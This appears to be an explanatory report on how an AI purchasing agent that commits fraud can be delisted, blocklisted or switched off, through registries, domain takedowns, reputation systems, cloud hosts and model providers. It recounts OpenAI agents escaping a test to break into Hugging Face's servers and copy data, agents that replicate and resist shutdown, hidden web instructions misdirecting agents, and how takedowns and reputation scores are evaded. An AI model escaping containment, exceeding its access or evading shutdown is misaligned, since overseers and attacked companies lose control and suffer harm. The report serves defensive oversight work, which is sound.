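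For an agent that registers directly, the index holds a signed record of at most 120 bytes. The record includes a time-to-live and the location of a longer document, AgentFacts, which lists the agent's abilities and contact addresses. People can pass around copies of the record and check the signature without going back to the index, which keeps the index fast but also means that an agent can still be reached after it is delisted.

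In the example by Raskar and colleagues, an index record lasts one hour, and an agent's most stable contact addresses last up to six. Someone who fetches the record just before the index removes the agent could use it almost an hour later to fetch the AgentFacts document, then rely on the addresses in that document for up to six more hours, or almost seven hours after the removal. Two agents that have already connected can keep communicating without the index until their session expires.

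The NANDA design is also supposed to revoke credentials in under a second, using credentials that last less than five minutes and status lists. A status list can change that quickly at its source, but a seller learns of the change only when it next checks the list.

*OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) describes a more centralised design. Registrars submit listings to a "Root platform", which verifies them and distributes them to the services where people search. Listings can be suspended or revoked, and the design covers sending status changes to caches. It also separates being publicly visible from being discoverable as trusted, so a suspended agent's record could remain available to investigators.

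A central platform's decision to suspend an agent could reach every search service that uses the platform's data, which is impossible in an open registry. A fraudulent owner could then list the agent somewhere else. Xu acknowledges that coordination between Root platforms still needs work, so a suspension on one might not apply on another.

Smaller curated lists are another option. Ethereum's *Minimal Agent Registry* is a proposed standard that would let anyone set up a registry on a blockchain, such as one for agents that carry out one kind of financial trade. A curator could refuse to admit a suspicious agent, but could remove one later only if the registry's code allowed it.

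### Hiding a record without deleting it

Most people read a blockchain through search sites such as 8004scan, which collects registrations from the chain and lets people browse them, as AltLayer explains. The operator of a search site can leave an entry out of the results but can't delete it from the chain, much as Google can drop a web page that still exists.

A search site can hide an entry without a key and easily undo it, so hiding suits cases where the evidence is still incomplete. But each site decides for itself. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, the standard deliberately leaves the handling of fake identities to such sites, and Quicknode's site gives less weight to reviews from wallets with little history. A seller who knows the agent's number can look it up without any search site, and anyone can build a new site that shows every entry.

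Search sites may also keep showing an agent whose registration file has disappeared. Quicknode's site displays "metadata unavailable" but leaves the agent in its results, along with its reviews. Sellers can't infer much from a missing file, because many entries, especially the earliest, never had a working one. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers 10,000 agents, of which 7,856 had no pointer to a file. Only 72 of the other 2,144 pointers led to a valid file.

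Sometimes nobody can take the file down. On BNB Smart Chain, one of the blockchains Xiong and colleagues studied, 81% of agents store the file in the registry entry itself. Files on IPFS, a peer-to-peer storage network, stay available as long as any participant keeps a copy. But most services listed in these files are at ordinary web addresses, so even a permanent file usually leads to a domain name that someone can suspend.

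### Taking away a domain name

Suppose the purchasing agent's file gives an address at a .com domain. To send a message there, a seller's computer queries a resolver, a server that looks up names for many users. The resolver queries the .com registry for the domain's name servers, then queries one of those for the numeric address of the agent's server.

The registrar, the company that sold the domain, can suspend it. The registry operator, which runs the master list of names under an ending such as .com, then stops publishing the domain. The operator can also suspend a domain without the registrar's help, or redirect it to a sinkhole, an investigator-controlled server that records every machine that tries to connect.

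Courts can give orders to either the registrar or the registry. Verisign, which runs the .com registry, is American, so a US court can order it to act on any .com name. In February 2012, Verisign redirected the gambling site Bodog.com on a US court's order, even though the site's owner had used a Canadian registrar.

A registrar may also have to act without a court order. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, has contracts with the registrars and registries for generic endings such as .com. Under amendments that took effect on 5 April 2024, a registrar with "actionable evidence" that someone is using a domain for abuse must promptly take reasonable steps to stop or disrupt the abuse. A registry operator must either act itself or refer the evidence to the registrar. The contracts set no deadline in hours. Country endings such as .de follow their own rules.

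The amendments define abuse narrowly, as malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to fake sites) and spam that delivers any of these. Placing fraudulent orders for electronic parts isn't on the list, so the purchasing agent's registrar would have no duty to act unless the agent's site also impersonated another company or spread malware. The sellers would have to rely on the registrar's own terms of service or go to court.

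A registrar also has good reason to hesitate, because suspending a domain takes down everything that uses it, including the company's website and email. If the company is honest and a hidden instruction has misled its agent, a suspension could cut off the email address where sellers are sending their warnings.

After a suspension, some sellers could still reach the agent through the domain. Resolvers save the answers they receive, and the .com registry lets them keep the list of a domain's name servers for two days. A resolver that fetched the list just before the suspension could keep using those name servers for almost two days, as long as they were still running. The numeric address they supply usually expires much sooner, but the resolver can request it from them again.

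Domains may become more important to agents' identities. One IETF draft would use ordinary domain names as agents' identifiers, so suspending a domain would take away the agent's name as well as its address. Some sellers might identify purchasing agents with Web Bot Auth, which relies on a public key at the agent's domain. If that domain were suspended, those sellers could no longer verify the agent's orders once their saved copies of the key expired.

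### Conficker and Avalanche

Registries have cut off far more domains than any one agent is likely to use. Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, was an early test. Each infected machine calculated a list of domain names from the date and tried to contact them for instructions. Defenders had to block every name on the day's list, because the worm's creators needed to register only one.

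The first versions of the Conficker worm generated 250 domain names a day. Every infected computer generated the same list, so researchers could work out the names in advance and have registries block them. Microsoft, security companies, ICANN and registry operators formed the Conficker Working Group in early 2009 to coordinate the blocking. Conficker's creators responded with a version that, from 1 April, generated 50,000 names a day across about 110 domain endings, many of them belonging to individual countries.

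Each machine with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day. If the defenders missed one name, each machine had a 1% chance of trying it that day, so about 10,000 of a million infected machines would have found it. The defenders therefore needed almost complete cooperation from registries around the world, and they largely succeeded. But the new version could also pass files directly between infected machines, and in April the attackers distributed an update this way.

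Blocking the names didn't remove the worm either. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years later.

Avalanche was a network that criminals used to distribute and control about 20 families of malware. On 30 November 2016, after an investigation of more than four years, authorities in 30 countries acted against it together. According to Europol, they arrested five people, seized 39 servers and had hosting companies take another 221 offline. They also seized, blocked or redirected more than 800,000 domains. A year later, Europol reported that 55% of the infected computers still had the malware, so the authorities extended the domain redirection for another year.

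These operations worked because the infected machines depended on outside instructions. Without a working domain, the malware kept running but received no instructions. Taking an AI agent's domain would do less to stop it, because the agent can make its own plans and may need no further instructions to keep placing orders.

Defenders would also have less time to prepare against an agent. The Conficker group could prepare because it knew the domain names in advance, and the Avalanche investigators had years to plan. An agent's owner can choose a new domain, register it in minutes and update the blockchain entry to match. Nobody could calculate the new name beforehand, but anyone watching the entry would see the change.

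### Names that no registrar controls

Some names exist only on a blockchain. Namecoin, which started in 2011, lets people register names ending in .bit, and only the holder of a name's key can change that name. A .bit name has no registrar or registry operator that could suspend or redirect it, but it expires if its holder stops renewing it.

Ordinary resolvers don't recognise .bit, so users need special software or a resolver that reads Namecoin's records for them. OpenNIC, a volunteer-run alternative to the standard domain name system, offered such resolvers. Malware authors began using these resolvers to find their command servers, and security companies responded by blocking some of OpenNIC's servers. In 2019, OpenNIC's members voted to stop supporting .bit. The names stayed on the blockchain, but malware could no longer look them up through OpenNIC.

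The operators of a more recent botnet, Kimwolf, turned to Ethereum for similar protection. They used the botnet to flood websites with traffic, according to ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025). XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports that unknown parties took down the botnet's domains at least three times before the operators switched to the Ethereum Name Service (ENS). Infected devices now look up a name on the blockchain to find their command server. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* notes that this leaves no company to serve with an order and no domain record to seize.

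An ENS name still has to lead to a machine, which others can cut off. Link11's *The bizarre cyber war over Kimwolf and Aisuru* reports that researchers at the network company Lumen blocked traffic to about 550 command servers of Kimwolf and a related botnet within four months. The operators had to keep moving to new servers. They could publish each new location under the same name, but defenders could also look for the changes because ENS records are public.

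On 19 March 2026, the US Justice Department and its partners announced that they had seized infrastructure belonging to Kimwolf and three other botnets, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In May, police arrested a Canadian man accused of running Kimwolf. CyberScoop reports that a rebuilt version, first active in February, was still in use months after the seizure. This version has a second way to find its servers if the Ethereum lookup fails. It isn't clear whether the people who made the original also made this one.

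As with .bit, the devices need a service that reads the blockchain. Kimwolf uses several public ones, which have many honest users, so Unit 42 recommends watching for unusual lookups instead of blocking the services. A television box has little reason to read Ethereum records, so its lookups stand out. Monitoring would be much less useful against the purchasing agent, which has a wallet and a registry entry on a blockchain and would make similar lookups every day.

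### Cutting the purchasing agent's pointers

Suppose the purchasing agent's registration file is on the company's own website, at the same .com domain where it receives messages.

| Pointer | Who can cut it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the blockchain registry | The owner can change it; whoever can replace the registry's code may be able to hide it | Every earlier pointer, permanently |
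| Result on a search site | That site's operator | Results on other sites, and the entry itself |
| Registration file | The company, its web host or whoever controls the domain | Copies on search sites until they fetch the file again |
| Domain name | The registrar or registry, on its own decision or a court's order | Saved answers at resolvers, for up to two days |
| Numeric address of the server | The hosting company; network companies can block traffic to it | The program, if the owner moves it to another server |
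| Ethereum name, if the owner adds one | The owner | The name, until it expires |

For a seller that wants to act quickly, the search sites are the best place to start, because they can hide the agent within minutes and restore it if the complaint is wrong. The registrar is a better place to complain if the agent's own site is deceiving people, because ICANN rules then require the registrar to respond.

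Before either step, the seller should save the registration file and any documents it links to. They are on the same domain as the agent's address, so if the domain is suspended, investigators would lose access to them too. The pointer on the blockchain would remain, but the page it leads to would no longer load.

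## Shared blocklists and the return under a new identity

A seller that has lost money to the purchasing agent can refuse its next order without involving an issuer, a registrar or a court. If the seller tells other sellers and they refuse the agent too, they can shut it out of a market that nobody runs. Email providers have shared lists of spammers since the 1990s.

### How a blocklist spreads a refusal

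Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, publishes lists of network addresses that send unwanted email. When a mail server receives a connection, it can look up the sender's address on one of these lists within a fraction of a second. If the address is there, the server can reject the message or mark it as spam. Spamhaus can't stop anyone from sending email, but so many mail servers use its lists that a listed sender may struggle to reach its customers.

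Web browsers warn users about dangerous sites in a similar way. Chrome used to keep a copy of Google's list and update it every 30 to 60 minutes. In March 2024, Google reported that the average malicious site existed for less than ten minutes, so many disappeared before an update could include them. Chrome now checks unfamiliar sites with Google's servers as the user visits them. A shared list of agents would have to be at least as fast, because the purchasing agent's 50 sub-agents can make 60,000 calls in ten minutes.

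Mastodon, free software for running a social network, is a closer parallel to an open market of agents. Thousands of independent Mastodon servers exchange posts, and each server's moderators decide which other servers to block. *Polarization in Decentralized Online Social Networks* (2023) describes how servers can publish their blocks in machine-readable form, with each block's severity and the reason for it.

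Most decentralized social media servers don't publish their blocklists. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, checked 1,807 servers with at least ten active users and found a public blocklist on 364 of them (20.1%). Only 169 of those gave reasons. Of the servers with at least 1,000 users, 45.3% published a list, compared with 13.9% of those with fewer than 25. Sellers might be even more reluctant to share their blocklists, because a list of bad customers could help their competitors.

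### From a complaint to an entry

Volunteers also compile Mastodon blocklists for other servers to copy, and sellers could handle complaints about agents in much the same way.

Anyone can propose an entry, for example by posting about a bad server under the hashtag #FediBlock. The maintainers decide how much agreement they need. A list called Seirdy Tier-0 includes a server only if at least 15 of 27 chosen blocklists already contain it, while The Bad Space requires only two communities to have flagged it. A high threshold protects an honest agent from one seller's grudge. But if a list of fraudulent agents required complaints from 15 sellers, at least 15 would have to lose money before an agent was listed.

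Some maintainers keep evidence, which they call "receipts", for each entry. A seller complaining about the purchasing agent could submit the signed order and the unpaid invoice, but neither document proves that the seller shipped the parts.

After approving an entry, the maintainer should sign it so that subscribers can detect a forged or altered copy. Subscribers may still receive the entry late. The FediCheck tool applies blocklist changes to Mastodon servers automatically, but the maintainers of one popular list update it weekly, and Zhang and colleagues found that manual review slows updates to other lists.

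Blocklist entries should expire, because the operator may have fixed its agent or sold the registry listing to someone else. The operator also needs a way to appeal. Spamhaus lets the owners of some listed addresses remove the entries themselves, but for its main list of known spam sources, the internet provider responsible for the address has to request removal.

An entry for the purchasing agent might look like this:

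| Part of the entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's DID, wallet address and registry number |
| Complaint | Three unpaid orders, with their dates |
| Evidence | Digital fingerprints of the signed orders and invoices, which the maintainer keeps |
| Advice to sellers | Refuse credit, but accept payment in advance |
| Signature | The maintainer's, with the names of the sellers that complained |
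| Expiry | 30 days, unless another seller complains |
| Appeal | A contact address and a deadline for the maintainer's reply |

A draft standard from Ethereum would leave such judgements to competing verification firms. They would run up to five checks on a registered agent, including a search for its wallet in databases of known threats. Each check gives a risk score from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the mean. The standard advises users to avoid agents that score above 80. But averaging can hide a serious risk. If an agent's wallet scores 100 because it belongs to a known thief, and the other four checks score 0, the mean is 20, which the standard classes as low risk.

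### What isolation did to Gab

In 2019, Gab, a social network popular with white supremacists, switched to Mastodon's software. Apple and Google had banned Gab's own app from their stores, and the switch would let people reach Gab through any Mastodon app. Rochko (2019) explains in *Gab switches to Mastodon's code* that Mastodon couldn't prevent this because its licence allows anyone to use the software.

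Moderators could still refuse to exchange posts with Gab, and many did. Techdirt's *Gab, Mastodon And The Challenges Of Content Moderation* (2019) quotes Rochko, who founded Mastodon, as saying of Gab, "Essentially, they're isolated." Only some makers of Mastodon apps blocked Gab.

Gab kept running. Vice's *The Nazi-Free Alternative to Twitter* describes it as the biggest server using Mastodon's software, and Mastodon's lawyers were still writing to Gab about the licence in October 2021. Gab could survive isolation because its members could talk to each other, but the purchasing agent can't buy anything if every seller refuses it. It could still operate if a few sellers didn't use the list.

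Other Mastodon blocks had similarly limited effects. Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, studied 214 blocks between servers running Mastodon or compatible software. They followed 661 accounts that had been in contact with the other server before the block, and compared them with similar accounts unaffected by the blocks. Accounts on the blocked servers became less active, while those on the blocking servers did not. The researchers found no evidence that either group's posts became less toxic. Blocking seems to do little harm to the servers that use it, but they can't expect it to improve behaviour on the servers they block.

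### Innocent parties on a blocklist

A shared list also spreads mistakes. If 500 sellers copy one list, a single false entry cuts an honest agent off from all of them. Agreement between lists is weaker evidence if their maintainers have copied from each other. Subscribers to Seirdy Tier-0 can't check for such copying, because its maintainer doesn't reveal which 27 lists it uses.

Some false entries may be deliberate. One moderator told Zhang and colleagues that right-wing users get queer people banned from social media by reporting them in large numbers, and worried that the same could happen with blocklists. A competitor could similarly organise complaints against an honest purchasing agent. Other mistakes come from gaps in what maintainers know, and two of the lists acknowledge a bias towards English-language sources or the perspectives of richer countries.

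Moderators may also block too much because it is safer for them. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Common Abuses on Mastodon*, large platforms have safety teams that can make finer distinctions, while Mastodon's moderators have a strong incentive to over-block. Many Western servers block two of the largest Mastodon servers, both based in Japan, over inappropriate content. These blocks also cut off users who never posted such content. A seller has a similar incentive whenever one bad order would cost more than the profit on several good ones.

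### Why sellers can't recognise a returning agent

A spammer on a blocklist has to rent or hijack another network address, but the purchasing agent's owner can create another DID in less than a second, for free. Posing as several parties in this way is called a Sybil attack. It can help a fraudster escape a block, or outvote honest participants when a list or reputation score depends on how many participants take each side.

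Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, without a central authority, strangers can't reliably stop someone from taking on new identities, except under unrealistic conditions. Suppose sellers give every new agent a difficult computing puzzle with a time limit. An honest agent on a cheap server has just enough time to solve one. A fraudster with 100 times as much computing power can solve 100 and pass as 100 agents. If the sellers set their puzzles at different times, the fraudster can reuse the same computer for each one, so there is no limit on the number of identities.

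Sellers could instead accept a newcomer if five established agents vouch for it. But once a fraudster has five accepted identities, they can vouch for any number of others. If 1,000 honest agents test newcomers at different times, even a fraudster with one cheap server can present a different identity to each group of five and get 200 identities accepted.

To prevent all this, everyone would need nearly equal computing power, all participants would have to test all newcomers at the same moment, and the number of participants required to vouch for a newcomer would have to exceed the number of dishonest ones. Douceur considers these conditions unachievable in a large system. The proof also helps explain why email blocklists work fairly well. Network addresses are harder to replace than DIDs because central organisations allocate them.

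### Why honest newcomers bear the cost

If sellers can't tell a returning fraudster from an honest newcomer, they have to be wary of both. Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled the consequences in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In each round of their model, participants meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see an identity's past behaviour, and newcomers replace the participants who leave after each round.

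When nobody can change identity, cheating isn't worthwhile, because others punish the cheat in the next round. But if new identities are free, the cheat can return as a newcomer. Participants then stay honest only if being a newcomer is unpleasant, so established participants have to treat some newcomers badly, including those who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does substantially better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes.

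If a tenth of the participants leave each round, established participants need to cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds. The average gain per participant falls only from 1 to about 0.95, but newcomers bear the loss.

Real markets usually treat newcomers more gently. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but shipped immediately to buyers with a good record. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send a card first. Sellers of electronic parts could likewise require an unfamiliar agent to pay in advance.

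### What a fresh start has to cost

To deter fraud, an identity's owner must have more to lose than to gain from one round of misconduct:

p × (D + S) > G

Here G is the gain before sellers block the identity, D is a deposit the owner can forfeit, S is the value of the identity's good standing, and p is the chance that the owner loses both D and S.

Suppose the purchasing agent orders parts on credit and never pays. Forty sellers each ship $500 of parts before the agent appears on their blocklist, and its owner resells the $20,000 of parts for $12,000. If there is an 80% chance that the owner loses both the deposit and the agent's good record, the two together must be worth more than $15,000 for the fraud to lose money on average. If the record is worth $3,000 to the owner in better terms, a deposit just above $12,000 is enough. A new agent without a record would need a deposit just above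 $15,000.

| What the sellers do | Owner's gain | Deposit and standing must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 sellers each give $500 of credit | $12,000 | $15,000 |
| The blocklist stops the agent after ten of those sellers | $3,000 | $3,750 |
| 40 sellers each give $50 of credit | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| 400 sellers each give $50 of credit | $12,000 | $15,000 |
| All sellers require payment in advance | $0 | $0 |

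Small credit limits don't help much if the agent can approach more sellers. Its sub-agents could place 400 orders in four seconds, before any blocklist could be updated. To prevent this, each seller could reserve part of the deposit before shipping, and refuse credit once other sellers had reserved the rest.

*AgentValve* (2026) similarly argues that a reputation scoring system does not limit how much money a buyer can lose by relying on a high score. The paper therefore proposes controls on the payments themselves.

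A deposit deters only an owner who plans the fraud. If a thief has stolen the agent's key, the company loses the deposit and the thief keeps the parts. The same can happen if a hidden instruction on a web page misdirects the agent, since whoever wrote it has no deposit at stake. The risk of losing the deposit would still give the company a strong reason to protect its key and test its agent.

### Reputation in the ERC-8004 registries

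ERC-8004 includes a public reputation registry as well as a list of identities, so it could in principle give an agent a reputation worth keeping. Besides counting listings, Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on the same three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and examined payments to agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
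| Agents with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The researchers call the services "live" in the study's abstract, but they counted services declared in a valid file, so the share that worked may be lower.

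To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers grouped those who had first received money from the same wallet. A shared source doesn't prove coordination, because strangers who withdrew their first coins from the same exchange could also share one. But some groups behaved like one person. On BNB Smart Chain, one wallet had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total. On Base, a single operator funded 80 wallets that each gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets never made another transaction.

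The registry doesn't require a reviewer to have dealt with the agent. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain came without evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of stablecoin payment that agents commonly use. An agent's owner can't rate it from their own address but can from a new wallet.

Scores are also easy to manipulate because the registry takes a plain average of ratings, and a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of (n + 1)t − nm moves the average to t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

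Limiting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would prevent that attack but not a slower one. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 could reach 90 with two more ratings of 100. The median agent on each of the three chains needed only one.

The purchasing agent's owner could therefore buy a good score for a new identity for a few cents or less, so reputation in this registry adds almost nothing to the cost of starting again. A blocklist based on low scores would also be dangerous, because a competitor on Base could ruin an honest agent's score for less than a cent.

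Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, requiring proof of a real transaction, and limiting the influence of each group of wallets with the same funder. They also suggest that reviewers put down a stake that they would lose if someone successfully disputed their rating. These changes would make manipulation more expensive. But the median protects a score only while most ratings are honest, and the reviewers flagged as coordinated wrote more than 90% of ratings on BNB Smart Chain and Base.

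### Who each remedy excludes

| Remedy | What happens to a returning fraudster | Which honest parties it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Has to pay again for each new identity | Companies without spare cash |
| One credential per person | Can't get another credential | People who can't or won't prove who they are |
| Limits for newcomers | Has to build up a record again | New companies that need credit or large orders |
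| Listing the principal | Has to find or create another principal | The principal's other agents |
| Listing the model family | Has to switch to another model | Everyone else who uses that model |
| Allowlist | Has to get approval again | Every agent that nobody has approved yet |

A $15,000 deposit would cost an honest company $1,200 a year if it borrowed the money at 8%, which could be more than a small buyer's credit is worth. Someone also has to decide when an owner forfeits the deposit. Friedman and Resnick point out that a non-refundable entry fee needs no such judge, but a fee large enough to deter a rich fraudster may keep out honest but poorer participants.

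One proposal is to give each person a single identifier for each market. An intermediary checks who the person is, then signs a new key without seeing it, using a blind signature. The person can trade under that key without revealing their name, but can't get a second one after sellers block the first. Systems that limit people in this way are often called proof of personhood. In 2008, Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", where people would meet in person and each receive one online identity.

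*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that this kind of certification could end Sybil attacks completely, but the checks may be expensive because someone has to do them manually or in person. The certifier also has to detect and revoke lost or stolen identities. A fraudster could still pay other people to use their identities. If one person ran 50 honest agents under a single credential, a fault in one could get all 50 blocked.

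Limits for newcomers are easier to introduce because a seller can set them without coordinating with others. But according to Friedman and Resnick, small first orders are a less efficient way to make newcomers earn trust than giving established participants some benefit, because both sides miss out on larger trades. A patient fraudster could also build up good records for dozens of identities at once, then use them all on the same day.

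Blocklisting the company behind an agent prevents the agent from returning under a new DID, provided that sellers require a credential naming the principal. A fraudster might then set up a shell company, which takes longer and costs more than creating a new DID. For an honest company, one faulty agent could get all its other agents blocked. Mastodon's moderators face the same difficulty when one user misbehaves on a well-run server, and some block only that user.

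Blocking a whole model family is harder to justify. The purchasing agent uses a commercial model that thousands of other businesses may also use, and sellers usually can't verify which model an agent runs on. A temporary block might make sense if a newly discovered flaw in the model let any web page take control of it.

An allowlist is the strictest option, because it admits only approved identities. Mastodon uses a mild version on its official website, which Rochko says promotes only servers that commit to opposing racism, sexism, homophobia and transphobia. Other servers can still operate, but newcomers are less likely to find them.

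A parts seller could give credit only to agents on an allowlist and require all others to pay in advance. The purchasing agent's owner then couldn't get parts without paying by returning under a new DID. Honest newcomers could still buy, but they would need the cash up front and would have to trust the seller to ship.

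## Cutting off an agent's computers and model access

Even if every seller refuses the purchasing agent's orders, its program can keep running and sending more. To halt it, someone has to control a machine it depends on. These include the rented server that runs its harness and the model provider's computers, which run the AI model. Both work whether or not the agent's credential is valid. Whoever controls either one can stop the agent from planning new orders without involving an issuer or a registry.

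### Who can switch an agent off

| Who | What they can see | How they find out | How fast they can act | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The program, its instructions and its logs | Its own monitoring, or a complaint | Seconds | Sub-agents it has lost track of, and orders already with sellers |
| Cloud host | The customer's account, payments and network traffic; on an ordinary server, also the disk and memory | An abuse report or a court order | Minutes | Copies at other hosts, and the wallet |
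| Model provider | The account, and the agent's requests and the model's answers | Its own monitoring, or a complaint that helps it find the account | In time to refuse the next request | The harness, the keys, and any step that needs no model |
| Owner of a sealed processor | Payments, network traffic and power use | An abuse report that identifies the machine | Seconds, by cutting the power | Encrypted copies stored elsewhere |

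These times start when someone decides to act. Reaching that decision usually takes much longer, because the host and the model provider rarely see the harm.

A seller can look up which hosting company owns the network address an order came from, and send it the signed order and its time of arrival. The host may be able to confirm that its customer's server contacted the seller at that moment. But encryption probably hides the contents of the connection, so a fraudulent order looks the same to the host as an honest one. The host could examine the server's disk, but may be reluctant to over an unpaid invoice. If it does act, it should suspend the server and save a copy of the disk rather than delete everything, so that the evidence is preserved and an honest company can restart the agent later.

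The model provider can see much more. If a hidden instruction misled the agent, the provider probably received that instruction in a request to the model and returned the fraudulent order in an answer. But the seller may not know which model the agent uses, and the provider's records identify customers by account, not by DID. A complaint should therefore quote the text of the order, which the provider can search for if it keeps its customers' requests. Some customers reach a model through a reseller, and closing the reseller's account would cut off all its other customers too.

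Without a model, the harness can still carry out steps that need no planning, such as repeating a scheduled order. An owner who wants the agent to continue can sign up with another provider or host, so switching off one machine may stop the agent only temporarily.

### What OpenAI could switch off in July 2026

OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent system". At that point, OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own agents.

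OpenAI took eight days to notice the activity. Its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test runs within hours that day. They linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July.

OpenAI could do this because the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, had never left its machines. The agents were acting on other companies' systems, but their models ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, points out that someone could, as a last resort, have walked up to those computers and "pulled the plug". The agents had not tried to obtain replacement computers. Hugging Face could not shut the models down and could only defend its own servers.

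Hugging Face still had to check and repair its systems after the models were stopped, because the agents had run code on dozens of its servers and copied some private data.

OpenAI already had monitoring that could have caught the agents sooner, but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

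### Models that no provider can withdraw

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can later stop offering the file, but they can't delete the copies people already have, block requests to those copies, or see how people use them.

If the purchasing agent ran on a downloaded model, there would be no model account to close. If the company ran that model on its own computers, only the company could stop the agent, unless someone cut its power or internet connection. But a capable model needs expensive hardware, which many operators would rent. In that case, the hosting provider could stop both the harness and the model.

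### Sealed processors

A host can usually inspect the servers it rents out. A trusted execution environment, or sealed processor, prevents this by encrypting the program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The machine's owner can't read the agent's keys or change its code, even with full control of the operating system.

Outsiders can still check which program is running by using remote attestation. The processor computes and signs a digital fingerprint of the code it has loaded. Anyone can then compare that fingerprint with one made from the published code. A seller could use this to accept only sealed agents whose code lets someone stop them.

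The owner of a sealed processor can cut its power, but Hu and Rong (2026) note in *Sovereign Agents* that the owner can't know what computation it is hosting. The owner therefore has to rely on other people's evidence to judge whether a shutdown is justified. Cutting the power also erases anything held only in memory, and investigators may be unable to read what remains on the disk.

Developers can give up control of an agent for a limited time. The developers of an agent called tee_hee_he generated the credentials for its X account and Ethereum wallet inside a sealed processor. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) explains that this design kept every developer from acting as the agent during the run, but included a recovery window with a timed release so they could regain control.

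### Agents that pay their own way

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that works without real-time oversight, pays for itself, can move or copy itself between machines, and adapts when conditions change. The paper describes four levels of progress toward such an agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computers that a person supplies | Ending the program or revoking its credentials |
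| 2. Self-funding | Earn enough to cover its costs | Shutting down its server, however much money it has |
| 3. Replicating | Start copies of itself on other machines | Removing copies faster than it starts them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its methods and code to keep going | No single party's action |

The purchasing agent is at level 1 while its company pays for the server and the model. It would reach level 2 if it covered those costs from its own earnings, but the host could still switch it off.

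At level 3, the outcome depends on how fast the agent gains copies and how fast it loses them. Ten copies that gain two a day and lose three will be gone in ten days. If they gain three and lose two, their number will double in the same time. Hosts can make elimination more likely by removing copies faster or by making new servers harder to obtain.

Qu and colleagues argue that the necessary techniques already exist separately, but acknowledge that nobody has yet combined them into a fully self-sovereign agent. They think governments and cloud companies can make such agents rarer but can't prevent them entirely. Hyperdimensional describes their arrival as inevitable, and its author reports meeting people, some with considerable resources, who intend to release groups of them.

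Experiments so far are more modest. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks and reported their first income from outside, but a first payment is still far from covering an agent's costs.

### Infrastructural hardness

Hu and Rong use the term "infrastructural hardness" for how strongly the systems an agent runs on resist intervention or collapse. They divide those systems into six layers.

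| Layer | Who can intervene |
|---|---|
| Cables and data centres | Their owners, who can cut power or connections |
| Internet | Network companies can block an address, though traffic may find another route |
| Blockchain | No single party, unless a program's code gives someone that power |
| Network of shared computers | Each owner can withdraw a machine, but the network can use others |
| Sealed processor | The machine's owner can switch it off but can't look inside; the manufacturer has no remote access |
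| Agent | Whoever its code puts in charge, possibly nobody |

An agent with sealed keys and a wallet on a major blockchain is much harder to stop than the same agent on an ordinary cloud server. But Hu and Rong also note that an agent remains vulnerable to a failure at any layer, so the weakest essential layer matters most to someone trying to halt it. A blockchain will preserve the purchasing agent's wallet, but the agent's program will still stop if its server loses power.

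Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024, is one of Hu and Rong's hardest cases. Marvin Tong of Phala Network, which provides computing on sealed processors, designed it as a contest between AI agents that issue their own tokens. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes rules that let an agent produce two offspring once its tokens reached a total market value of 500,000. Token holders voted on the offspring's purpose and characteristics.

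According to Hu and Rong, even Spore.fun's developers can't terminate its agents or read their keys. The agents still depend on Phala's network of machines, the Solana blockchain, and demand for their tokens. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) mentions that market pressure drove some of the agents to extinction, so an agent that its developers can't terminate can still stop for lack of funding.

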